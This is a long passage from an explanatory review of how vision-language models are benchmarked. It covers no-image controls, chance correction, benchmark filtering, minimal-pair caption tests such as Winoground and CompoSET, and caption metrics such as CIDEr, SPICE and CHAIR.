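MMMU-Pro was supposed to be hard to answer without the images. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built it from an earlier benchmark, MMMU, after finding that models without image input could answer some of its questions. One question showed a cartoon about the Grange, an organisation of American farmers, and asked which group supported it most strongly. A model that has learned what the Grange was can choose "Western farmers" without the cartoon. Yue and colleagues removed many such questions and raised the number of options from four to as many as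 ten.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist and used GPT-5 to check models' replies for any sign of doubt. On average, the models confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. A detailed description of a picture in a model's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model used an image.

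They also trained a model that could not use images, a small version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The wording of the questions and options must have given away many of the answers, which undermines ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays. The result is weaker evidence about how the frontier models or the radiologists answered, because the small model had trained on questions from the same source.

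In another experiment, the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that a model answering as if it had the image uses patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when told to guess. The guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason, so the warning was not the only difference. Still, a test designer who looks for faulty questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some. Asadi and colleagues note that the makers of MicroVQA used such a check.

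The models may rely partly on memory of the benchmarks, which are public. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

### Subtracting chance

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is therefore 0.63. Because the score includes correct guesses, it does not show that 63% of the model's success had nothing to do with the pictures. A model that got 50% on a set of yes-or-no questions without images and 80% with them would also score 0.63. Random guessing would give 50%, so that model would have no shortcut, and everything it achieved beyond chance would have come from the pictures.

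The correction is simple. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, and that a guess is right with probability *g*, the chance level. Its score will be *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so

*k* = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

If *n* is the score without images and *w* the score with them, dividing the first *k* by the second gives

(*n* − *g*) / (*w* − *g*).

In the yes-or-no example this is 0 / 30, or zero.

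The chance level for MMMU-Pro depends on the number of options. Asadi and colleagues describe it as a four-option test, but Yue and colleagues report up to ten options and a chance level of 12.8%. With that chance level, GPT-5.1's corrected ratio is 35.1 / 63.2, or 0.56. The same questions with their original options, usually four, have a chance level of 24.9%. If Asadi and colleagues used that version, the corrected ratio is 0.45.

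The next table applies the correction to the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues published how many questions each model got right without images. The chance level is 12.8% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two, whose questions have five options.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
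| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
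| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The main finding still holds after the correction, since every ratio is well above zero. But the counts don't support the claim in *Mirage* that every model scored more points without images than it gained with them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained almost 37 points with them. It also had the lowest score without images and the highest with them on all three benchmarks, so at least in this comparison the strongest model depended on the images most.

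Chance matters even more for VQA-RAD, which consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. If the two answers are about equally common, a model that scores 80% with images will get a mirage score of about 0.63 even if it uses no shortcut. This may explain some of the apparent weakness of medical benchmarks.

The plain ratio would have been badly misleading in one of Pitta and colleagues' experiments. They tested Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a version of SNLI-VE with hand-corrected labels. It scored 44.5% with the pictures and 36.0% when they replaced every picture with a black rectangle. The ratio is 0.81, higher than any in the table. A program that always answered "entailment" would have scored 35.4%, and the model gave that label to 84% of the black rectangles. Its explanation for one of them described two people in basketball jerseys. The ratio was high mainly because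 the model did so badly with the pictures, and there was no sign of a useful shortcut.

The dataset could still contain shortcuts despite that result. Xie and colleagues' text-only model scored 66.7% on the older labels after learning from the dataset's training sentences, but Llama had received no such training. When Pitta and colleagues trained Llama on the task, its score rose to 83.3% with the pictures. Some of that improvement could come from the same patterns in the wording. Pitta and colleagues did not repeat the black-rectangle test on the trained version, which would have measured how much.

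### Removing the questions that need no picture

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning existing benchmarks. They asked three models each question once without its image, removed every question that at least one model got right, and compared the models on the rest. This left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

The procedure also removes questions that models answer correctly by luck. On a five-option question, three independent random guesses include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. Three models guessing at random would therefore remove about half of MicroVQA even if every question needed its picture. The procedure removed 77%.

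The remaining questions are also not a fair sample. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. A likely reason is that when a picture does not help, the model falls back on the answer it would have given without it, and cleaning kept only questions where that answer was wrong. The removed questions may also have been easier in other ways, for example because they relied on common knowledge. For both reasons, the fall overstates how much of the original score came from shortcuts.

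MMMU-Pro gave the opposite result. GPT-5.1 still answered 67.1% of the remaining 428 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. No model had answered any of these questions correctly without its image, so this is the best evidence in the study that the models do use pictures. Asadi and colleagues accept this, writing "We do not claim that models never use images". They also report that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, however, GPT-5.1 fell behind Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 1.1 points, or about five questions.

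Running a model several times on each question helps keep a filter from removing questions that the model guessed correctly by luck. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues ran four text-only models ten times each and removed a question if at least three of them got it right more than five times. A model picking at random among four options would get a given question right more than five times in ten only about 2% of the time. Repetition helps less when a model is biased towards one answer, because it will give that answer on most attempts even if it has no grounds for it.

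In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) filtered 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five models answered each question eight times without the image. They averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, where random choice gives about 22%. Yuan and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions on which the models averaged above 80% and other questions on which they averaged above 50%. The threshold was higher for yes-or-no questions because they are easier to guess. This removed 40.7% of the pool. Yuan and colleagues then removed questions that nearly every model got right with the image and questions with faulty answers, which left 7,262.

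Of the 27 models that Yuan and colleagues tested on this smaller set, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 66.8%. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the full pool, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Some agreement was inevitable, because the smaller set is part of the full pool and the models range from 2 billion parameters to the best commercial systems. Still, the correlation suggests that questions answerable from text alone inflate scores more than they change the order of models that differ a lot in ability.

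Filters also go out of date as models improve. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, point out that Video-MME's developers had already removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Later models can answer many of the remaining questions without it. On Video-MMMU, where chance is 9.8%, GPT-4o scored 38.6% without the video, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.1%. On Video-MME, where chance is 25.0%, they scored 47.0%, 51.3% and 58.2%. All three models now have successors, and a successor's higher score on either benchmark could come from better use of the video or from better guessing.

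Their examples show that the shortcuts can rely on ordinary knowledge. One question asks where a person is pouring cooking oil, with the options into the sink, onto the floor, onto the counter and into the wok. Another asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and the right answer is that it becomes more colourful. To answer these, a model needs to know something about cooking oil and decoration, but it doesn't need to recognise either in a video.

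### Shortcuts that use the picture

A no-image control cannot detect a shortcut that depends on the picture. For example, a model may say there is a glove in a photograph because it recognises a baseball field. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied this with seven open models, mostly on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a given object. Without images, six of the models scored 50% or 51% and the seventh scored 57%. With images, they scored between 94% and 98%. By the usual control, POPE has almost no text shortcut, and Lan and colleagues conclude that the models use visual input.

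Lan and colleagues then removed parts of the visual input. These models represent a picture as a series of image tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language part of the model processes along with the words. When they deleted 75% of the image tokens at random, two of the models lost only about 3 points on POPE. Blacking out three quarters of the picture itself lowered scores more, but the seven models still scored between 76% and 81%.

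Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 96% of the questions about objects that were present. When Lan and colleagues blacked out the object's exact shape, it still answered "yes" to 90%. "Yes" can be a reasonable answer here, since a glove-shaped black patch on a player's hand is fairly good evidence of a glove. When they blacked out a whole rectangle around the object, which also hid its outline, the figure fell to 74%.

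Replacing the object with an unrelated one was a stricter test, because the right answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time, which suggests that they were relying partly on the rest of the scene, not just checking for the object.

Lan and colleagues looked for a cause in the image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into tokens. They divided the picture into a grid of 16 blocks and compared the tokens from each block at successive layers. In the early layers, tokens from the same block were more like one another than like tokens from elsewhere, but by layer 23 this difference had almost disappeared. If each token near the end of the encoder carries information about the whole picture, deleting most of them may remove less information than it seems to, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They did not alter the layers to see whether the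 answers changed, so the link between this loss of difference and the models' errors remains a hypothesis.

Another approach is to use pictures in which the usual expectation is wrong. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built the ContraSense benchmark from generated images of things like a black banana or a burning ice cube. Generating the images avoids the difficulty Goyal and colleagues had with bananas, since an image generator can produce one in any colour. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the eight models, scored 60.0%, compared with 96.0% for people. It scored 86.1% on ordinary generated images.

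Lin and colleagues ask six questions about each image and give credit for the image only if the model answers all six correctly. GPT-4.1 did so for 60.0% of the images, so its share of correct answers could be anywhere from 60% to 93%, depending on how many questions it missed on the others. The 26-point drop from ordinary images is more informative, because Lin and colleagues scored both sets in the same way. It indicates that models do worse when a picture goes against expectation, although strange pictures may also be harder to make out.

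Their no-image control supports the same conclusion. With random noise in place of the images, the models averaged above 95% on a common-sense question about the ordinary images and did far worse on a question about what was odd in the strange ones. But the two questions are different, so the gap does not measure the effect of expectation alone. The models also chose the first option more often than the last, and the scoring program counted a reply without a recognisable letter as "A". Both can change a score even if the models interpret the images in the same way. Another limitation is that all eight models are now old.

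*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model has the right information and still follows the text. In one example, a picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Fang and colleagues selected cases where a model gave the same wrong word with and without the picture. In 93% of these cases, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, still said "yes" to a question like "Is soccer being played in the image?" They conclude that language habits can override visual evidence that a model has recognised correctly. But the right answer to that question was always "yes". When the right answer was "no", as when asked whether the women were playing volleyball, the same model passed only 16% of the time. A general tendency to say "yes" would produce the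 same pattern, so the model may not have recognised the soccer at all.

### Which ability a controlled score supports

A matching score well above the no-image score is evidence for the first of the four abilities that make up understanding a word, applying words to things in a picture. GPT-5.1's 67.1% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro questions is an example. But that score is for whole questions, many of which need subject knowledge as well as recognition, so it is hard to tell which words the model applied correctly. The evidence is weaker on a benchmark like POPE, where a model can often guess the object from the rest of the scene.

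The no-image score is some evidence of the second ability, drawing inferences from words, because choosing the wok over the sink requires knowing what people do with cooking oil. The evidence is rather weak, since memorised questions and badly written options also raise the score. Neither score is evidence about using a word to get something done or adjusting to a partner.

For "teal", the strongest version of these tests would pair the photograph of the boy with an almost identical one in which his shirt is red. A model that calls the first shirt teal and the second red, and does the same for enough such pairs, is very likely applying the colour words to the shirts.

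## Matching tests built from minimal differences

Some wrong captions for the photograph of the boy in the teal shirt and his bear in the red one are harder to reject than others. A model can reject "A bus beside a river" by noticing that there is no bus. To reject "A boy in a teal shirt holding a dog", it has to tell a toy bear from a dog. "A boy in a red shirt holding a bear in a teal one" is harder, because every object and colour it mentions is in the picture. The model has to connect each colour with the right shirt, which researchers call binding.

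A foil that differs from the correct caption in one respect leaves a model fewer shortcuts than a random wrong caption. If the model fails, the researcher also knows which difference it missed.

Results depend heavily on the kind of model. A CLIP-style matcher has two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) without access to the other's input, and the matching score is the similarity of the two vectors. Image search uses such matchers because a company can compute the picture vectors once and store them. A conversational model such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 processes the picture and the words together and writes a reply.

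### One wrong word

Shekhar and colleagues took care to make FOIL's wrong captions plausible. An earlier dataset had paired "two elephants standing next to each other in a grass field" with "a herd of giraffes standing next to each other in a dirt field". A model that confused the animals could still choose the right caption by telling grass from dirt.

FOIL alters captions by replacing one noun with another from the same broad COCO category. It replaces a noun only if at least two of the picture's captions use it, so the object is probably prominent. The new noun cannot name anything else that annotators marked in the picture. For each picture, FOIL keeps the altered caption that a captioning program rated most probable. The training and test sets use different word pairs, which stops models from learning that certain replacements are always wrong.

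A text-only model trained on the captions got 55.6% right, where chance is 50%. The best model with access to the pictures reached 64.1%, and people reached 92.9% by majority vote. The models tended strongly to answer "correct". The best one accepted 91.9% of the right captions but caught only 36.4% of the foils, compared with 25.0% for the text-only model. Mistakes were more common when the two nouns were close in meaning, like "cat" and "dog".

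People made some mistakes too. Every rater accepted a caption about "blue and banana large birds", where "banana" had replaced "orange". A foil is useful only if it is false, and automatic replacement doesn't guarantee that.

### The same words in another order

A model can catch FOIL's errors by checking each noun against the picture, without working out how the sentence fits together. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by pairing captions that use the same words in a different order, as in "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and found a photograph for each on Getty Images, producing 400 items with two captions and two photographs each.

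Let *C*₀ and *C*₁ be the captions, and let *I*₀ and *I*₁ be the photographs they describe. The model gives every combination a score *s*(*C*, *I*). An item then passes or fails on three measures:

- The text score passes if the model picks the right caption for each photograph: *s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁).
- The image score passes if it picks the right photograph for each caption: *s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀).
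- The group score passes if both of the others do.

If the scores were random, a model would pass the text score a quarter of the time, because it has to win two comparisons, and the same is true of the image score. The chance level for the group score is higher than 1/4 × 1/4, because the two measures use the same four scores. Delisle and Perona (2026) prove in *CompoSET* that it is one in six. An item passes the group score exactly when the two right combinations have the two highest scores. Four random scores can fall in 24 orders, and the right combinations take the top two places in four of them, which gives 4/24, or 16.7%.

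Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Image 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The image score passes because caption 0 scores higher with image 0 (0.90) than with image 1 (0.80), and caption 1 scores higher with image 1 (0.75) than with image 0 (0.70). The text score fails because image 1 scores higher with caption 0 (0.80) than with caption 1 (0.75), so the group score fails too.

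A text-only model can never pass the text score on such an item, because it picks the same caption for both images. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, also can't pass, because the two captions contain the same words.

In 2022, CLIP had a text score of 30.75%, an image score of 10.50% and a group score of 8.00%. None of the 19 model versions that Thrush and colleagues tested reached chance on the group score. The best scored 14.50%, while online workers scored 85.50%.

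Models probably did worse than random numbers because they tended to score one caption or one photograph higher regardless of what it was paired with. Random scores don't have this bias, so they sometimes put both right combinations on top. On items whose photographs came from the same series, most models had a group score of zero, which Thrush and colleagues also attribute to this kind of bias.

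Winoground tests more than word order. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found composition relevant in only 171 of the 400 items. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. A model could therefore fail some items even if it binds words correctly.

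### A more forgiving scoring rule

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates what models can do. Under their rule, an item passes if

*s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) + *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁) + *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀).

There are only two ways to pair two captions with two photographs, so the chance level is one half. In the example above, the scores for the right pairing add up to 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65 and those for the wrong one to 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50, so the model passes the item.

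The model in the example scores caption 0 higher than caption 1 with both photographs, perhaps because caption 0 is the more ordinary sentence. But the lead is 0.20 with image 0 and only 0.05 with image 1, so the photograph does affect the scores, and the matching rule gives credit for that effect. A fixed bonus for one caption appears once on each side of the inequality and cancels out, as does a fixed preference for one photograph.

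On Winoground, GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% with the group score to 91.38% with the matching rule. Part of the rise comes from the matching rule's higher chance level. With the correction for guessing used earlier for question answering, GPT-4.1 got 64% of the way from chance to perfect with the group score and 83% with the matching rule.

Zhu and colleagues present 91.38% as the first result above the human estimate of 85.5%, but that estimate is a group score, and GPT-4.1's group score is 69.75%. The human estimate comes from online workers who saw one caption and one photograph at a time and said whether they matched. At least ten people judged each combination, and the share who said yes served as its score.

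People would score at least 85.5% under the matching rule, because every item that passes the group score also passes the matching rule, and their score would very likely be higher. In one item, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, and this tie made the item fail the group score. But they preferred the right photograph for the other caption, so the item would have passed the matching rule. Thrush and colleagues expected human scores to be higher if people had seen both captions and both photographs together.

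The study's title refers to a separate method that adapts a model during the test. The model first chooses a pairing for each item, and the method keeps the 15% to 30% of items where the chosen pairing wins by the widest margin. It trains the model on those pairings as if they were correct, then repeats this with a lower threshold until it covers more than 90% of the items. The method never uses the right answers. Zhu and colleagues ran it only on models they could train, so GPT-4.1's gain comes entirely from the change of rule.

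| Winoground | Kind of model | Group score | Matching rule | Matching rule after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | CLIP-style matcher | 7.25% | 60.00% | 65.44% |
| SigLIP-B16 | CLIP-style matcher | 10.25% | 67.00% | 72.50% |
| SigLIP-L16 | CLIP-style matcher | 13.00% | 69.50% | 72.75% |
| SmolVLM | Small conversational model | 7.25% | 61.75% | 63.38% |
| GPT-4.1 | Large conversational model | 69.75% | 91.38% | Not run |
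| People | | 85.50% | At least 85.50% | |
| Chance | | 16.67% | 50% | |

The rule accounts for most of the gain for every model in the table. Zhu and colleagues point out that one could also train a model on its own pairings until it passed the group score. But this only makes the model memorise the answers it has already given.

Under the matching rule, a bag-of-words model ties on every Winoground item, so SigLIP-L16's score of 69.5% means that it has some sensitivity to word order. On ColorSwap, a test in which two captions exchange their colours, the same model goes from 37.00% to 91.33%, so its vectors must contain a fair amount of information about how colours and objects are arranged. This may still fall short of binding. For example, if the image generator behind ColorSwap tends to draw the first object in a caption larger, a matcher that gives more weight to the first words could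 exploit that.

The matching rule is better for testing whether a model detects a difference at all. The group score is closer to what matters in image search, where a person types one caption and has no second caption to cancel out the model's preferences.

### One picture with several captions

Altering captions is faster than finding photographs by hand. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, used this method to build ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), a test with more than 50,000 cases. According to *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023), a model sees one image with two captions in the attribute and relation parts, and with five in the word-order parts. CLIP-style matchers often did poorly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that this is because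 they are trained to find the right caption in a large collection, where few captions contain the same words in another order, so they can succeed without learning what the order means.

With only one picture, though, a text-only model can do well by picking the more natural caption. ARO's foils, for example, include "The grass is eating the horse." *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models, one that estimates how plausible a statement is and one that grades grammar. On nine of ten tasks from earlier benchmarks, at least one of them beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

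Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to fix this. ChatGPT was told to write sensible, grammatical foils, and people removed any that were true of the picture. Hsieh and colleagues then measured how much more plausible and grammatical each right caption was than its foil. They discarded items until each gap favouring the right caption was balanced by a matching gap favouring the foil in another item, so the two text-only models could no longer use these differences to choose the right caption. Training matchers on altered captions had produced large gains on earlier benchmarks, but only limited gains on SugarCrepe's 7,512 items.

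Other text-only models still do well on SugarCrepe. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) audited 17 benchmarks and found four biases.

The first is length. Some SugarCrepe foils add an object or an attribute to the correct caption, and a longer sentence nearly always has a lower total probability. Meta's language model LLaMA 2 picked the correct caption in 92.0% of the items with an added object by choosing the more probable caption. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the log-probability by the caption's length, its accuracy fell to 16.3%.

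The second bias is plausibility, which Hsieh and colleagues had tried to remove. The grammar model they used as a filter scores close to chance on SugarCrepe, at 52.7%, but two closely related models score 67.8% and 68.5%, and a different language model scores 79.5%. Balancing a test against one text-only model therefore does little to stop others from scoring above chance.

The third bias comes from COCO, the source of many of the right captions. Udandarao and colleagues tested a captioning model on SugarCrepe without the pictures, and it averaged 79.0%, or 82.4% after further training on COCO captions. CLIP averaged 72.9% with the pictures. The last bias affects tests where the model chooses between pictures. If the right picture is a photograph and the wrong one came from an image generator, the model can choose by style.

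Text-only scores on FOIL were low in 2017 but have also risen since. VALSE, a later benchmark, reuses FOIL's items but shows the right and wrong captions together. A text-only captioning model with extra COCO training picked the right one 90.9% of the time, against 88.8% for CLIP. Part of the increase must come from the format, because comparing two captions is easier than judging one, as Shekhar and colleagues noted.

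Given these results, a score in the seventies or eighties doesn't show whether a model uses the pictures, though this doesn't prove that CLIP ignores them. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, using more than one foil, and scoring in both directions, as Winoground does.

### One change within the same scene

The two photographs in a Winoground pair usually show different places and objects, because annotators searched for each one separately. Delisle and Perona found that about 97% of the pixels differ between paired pictures in Winoground and similar benchmarks. A model may therefore score one picture higher for reasons unrelated to the caption.

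CompoSET uses an image generator to draw a scene and then change one thing in it, such as turning a red metal tin blue. On average, each edit changes 8% of the pixels. There are 1,776 pairs from 80 scenes, covering 16 kinds of edit. One of the two researchers checked every pair and threw out 22.4% of the attempts, usually because the generator had changed something else as well.

Delisle and Perona also rate nine earlier benchmarks in a table, using criteria such as keeping the scene the same, having several foils per scene and scoring in both directions. Only CompoSET, which they designed to meet these criteria, meets all of them. The table is more useful for its details on the earlier benchmarks. What's Up, for example, keeps the scene the same but covers only spatial relations between two objects.

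All 22 CLIP-style matchers were at or below chance on CompoSET's group score. The best, SigLIP 2, scored 13.9%. It scored 15.2% on Winoground, also below chance, but 49.5% on BiVLC, which pairs photographs with generated pictures of different scenes. Much of the BiVLC score may therefore come from differences between the pictures that are unrelated to the captions' meaning.

The most informative comparison is between two kinds of colour edit. One gives an object a colour that was not there before, so a matcher only has to detect the new colour. The other swaps the colours of two objects, so both pictures contain both colours and a matcher has to bind each colour to the right object. The matchers' group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4% on new colours, but 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less on swapped colours. The exception, DreamLIP, scored 18.6%. Its developers trained it on detailed captions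 and shorter pieces of them, which may have helped it learn which colour belonged to which object.

Delisle and Perona conclude from scores this far below chance that the matchers systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours. A fixed preference for one caption would produce the same result. For example, in their own analysis of What's Up, CLIP leaned towards "on". It chose the right caption 92.2% of the time when the answer was "on" but only 22.3% of the time when it was "under", and its group score for that pair was 3.9%.

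In CompoSET, the two pictures are so alike that their vectors are nearly identical, so even a slight bias toward one caption could outweigh the effect of the edit. The matching rule would help to distinguish this bias from a real tendency to favor the wrong assignment, because a matcher with that tendency would score below 50% on it.

Conversational models can do better. On a sample of 200 items, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, three times that of the best matcher. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had 13.0%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 12.0%. All three now have successors. They were scored differently from the matchers, since each model answered four questions per item, choosing between two captions or two pictures each time. A model answering at random would get all four right one time in 16, so the lower two scores are not necessarily worse than guessing.

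The order of the options mattered a great deal. When choosing between pictures, Gemini was right 76.5% of the time if the correct picture came first and 30.0% if it came second. Delisle and Perona therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the captions for CompoSET, which may have given it some advantage.

### Recognising the parts and combining them

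When a model fails on a full caption, it may not have recognised one of the objects, or it may have recognised them all and mixed them up. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by breaking captions into short statements, such as "There is a sofa in the image." The test replaces one word in each statement and makes the same replacement in the full caption. CLIP scored the correct short statement above the altered one 69.5% of the time and lost 2.3% of that accuracy on full captions.

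CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on altered captions, made the largest gain on SugarCrepe, from 81.0% to 87.0%. It recognised more of the parts (72.6%) but lost 3.7% on full captions, so its training had apparently improved recognition more than the ability to combine words. The conversational models recognised considerably more and had smaller, steadier losses. Every type of model still did worse as captions grew longer. Adding attributes made mistakes about attributes more likely but had little effect on mistakes about objects.

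These losses look small next to the collapse on exchanged colours in CompoSET, probably because Gandhi and colleagues replaced a word with a new one, and a model could catch the error by detecting that the thing it named was absent from the image.

Miranda and colleagues helped matchers handle exchanged words by cutting the picture into overlapping crops and the caption into phrases such as "white dog", finding the crop that best matched each phrase, and averaging those scores. This raised the group score of a SigLIP 2 model from 8.2% to 50.6% on natural pictures, and from 4.8% to 95.3% on computer-drawn scenes with exchanged colours. With exchanged sizes, the score rose only to 17.2%, presumably because enlarging a crop makes a small object look big. The matcher can evidently recognise a white dog when the dog fills the picture. But the cropping does much of the binding, so the result is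 better evidence about the combined system than about the matcher alone.

Binding can also be tested with captions that repeat words instead of exchanging them. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) tested 20 CLIP and SigLIP models with every possible combination of a caption's objects and colours, including repeats. For a red cube and a blue sphere, there are 15 wrong captions, among them "a red cube and a red cube". The models were highly susceptible to captions with repeated objects or colours. A matcher that passes a simple exchange test may therefore still choose a caption that omits half the scene.

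### What a pass supports

A group score well above chance on captions with the same words is good evidence that a model binds words to the right objects. GPT-4.1's 69.75% on Winoground is the clearest example here, because a text-only or bag-of-words model would score zero. This is stronger evidence than success on single-question matching tests, where a model could often succeed by detecting one object.

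Memorization may explain some of the Winoground score, since the test has been public since 2022. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on the newer CompoSET, but the two results also differ in the model, the scoring method and the size of the visual differences. The lower score could just as easily reflect difficulty in seeing a small edit as a failure to understand the words.

Binding is also only part of knowing how to apply a word. To pass an item that swaps the colours of the boy's shirt and the bear's, a model has to tell teal from red and match each colour to the right shirt. A model that called every blue or green thing "teal" would still pass.

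## Describing images in words

Describing a photograph requires a model to produce words that a matching test would supply. If the photograph shows a teal shirt, the model has to select the colour as worth mentioning, produce the word "teal" when "blue" would do for most readers, and stop before listing every button. With no candidates to choose from, it is very unlikely to produce a good sentence by luck. But thousands of different sentences describe the photograph correctly, so scoring a description is much harder than scoring a multiple-choice answer.

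Suglia and colleagues place two other tasks in the generative family besides captioning and writing referring expressions. In dense captioning, the model describes marked regions of a picture, and in visual storytelling, it writes a story about a series of pictures.

### Overlap with human captions

Most older automatic scores compare a model's caption with captions that people wrote for the same picture. CIDEr, from 2015, counts shared words but gives rare ones more weight, because "teal" tells a reader more about a picture than "a" does. The weight of a word is

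log(pictures in the collection / pictures whose human captions use the word).

The score is the cosine between the two captions' word weights. To calculate it, one multiplies each shared word's two weights, adds up the products, and divides the total by the square root of (sum of squared weights in one caption × sum of squared weights in the other).

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures and the human caption is "A boy in teal holding a bear". The words "a" and "in" occur with every picture, so their weight is log 1 = 0. In base 10, "boy" and "holding" each occur with 100 pictures and weigh 1, "bear" occurs with 10 and weighs 2, and "teal" occurs only with this picture and weighs 3. The squared weights of the human caption add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 15.

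| Model's caption | Weighted words it shares | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy holding a bear | boy, holding, bear | 6 / √(6 × 15) | 0.63 |
| A boy in teal | boy, teal | 10 / √(10 × 15) | 0.82 |
| A bear in teal holding a boy | all four | 15 / √(15 × 15) | 1.00 |

The second caption scores higher than the first, despite sharing fewer words with the human caption, because one of its shared words is rare. The third is absurd but gets the maximum score. The full version of CIDEr averages the result over sequences of one to four words, which would lower the third caption's score somewhat, but that caption still shares five of the human caption's six two-word sequences.

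SPICE, from 2016, compares the facts in captions instead of their wording. A program breaks each caption into objects, properties and relations, such as "boy", "shirt is teal" and "boy holds bear". The score combines the share of the model's facts that appear in the human captions with the share of the human facts that appear in the model's caption. If people wrote "a boy in a teal shirt holding a bear in a red shirt", then "a boy in a red shirt holding a bear in a teal shirt" gets full marks despite the swapped colours, because both captions produce the same list of facts. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *CapProbe* that matching objects, properties and relations one by one breaks the links between them.

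### Scores that use the picture

CLIPScore needs no human caption for comparison. It uses CLIP's score for how well the caption matches the picture, so it has the same trouble with binding as other CLIP-style matchers. The caption with the two shirts exchanged is likely to score about as well as the right one. CLIP also accepts only 77 tokens of text, so Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) had to exclude longer descriptions from a study in *When More Words Say Less*.

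CHAIR, from 2018, counts objects that a caption names but the picture does not contain, which researchers call object hallucinations. One version is the share of captions with at least one false object, and the other is the share of false objects among all objects mentioned. If ten captions mention five objects each and two of the captions include one false object each, the first score is 2/10 and the second is 2/50.

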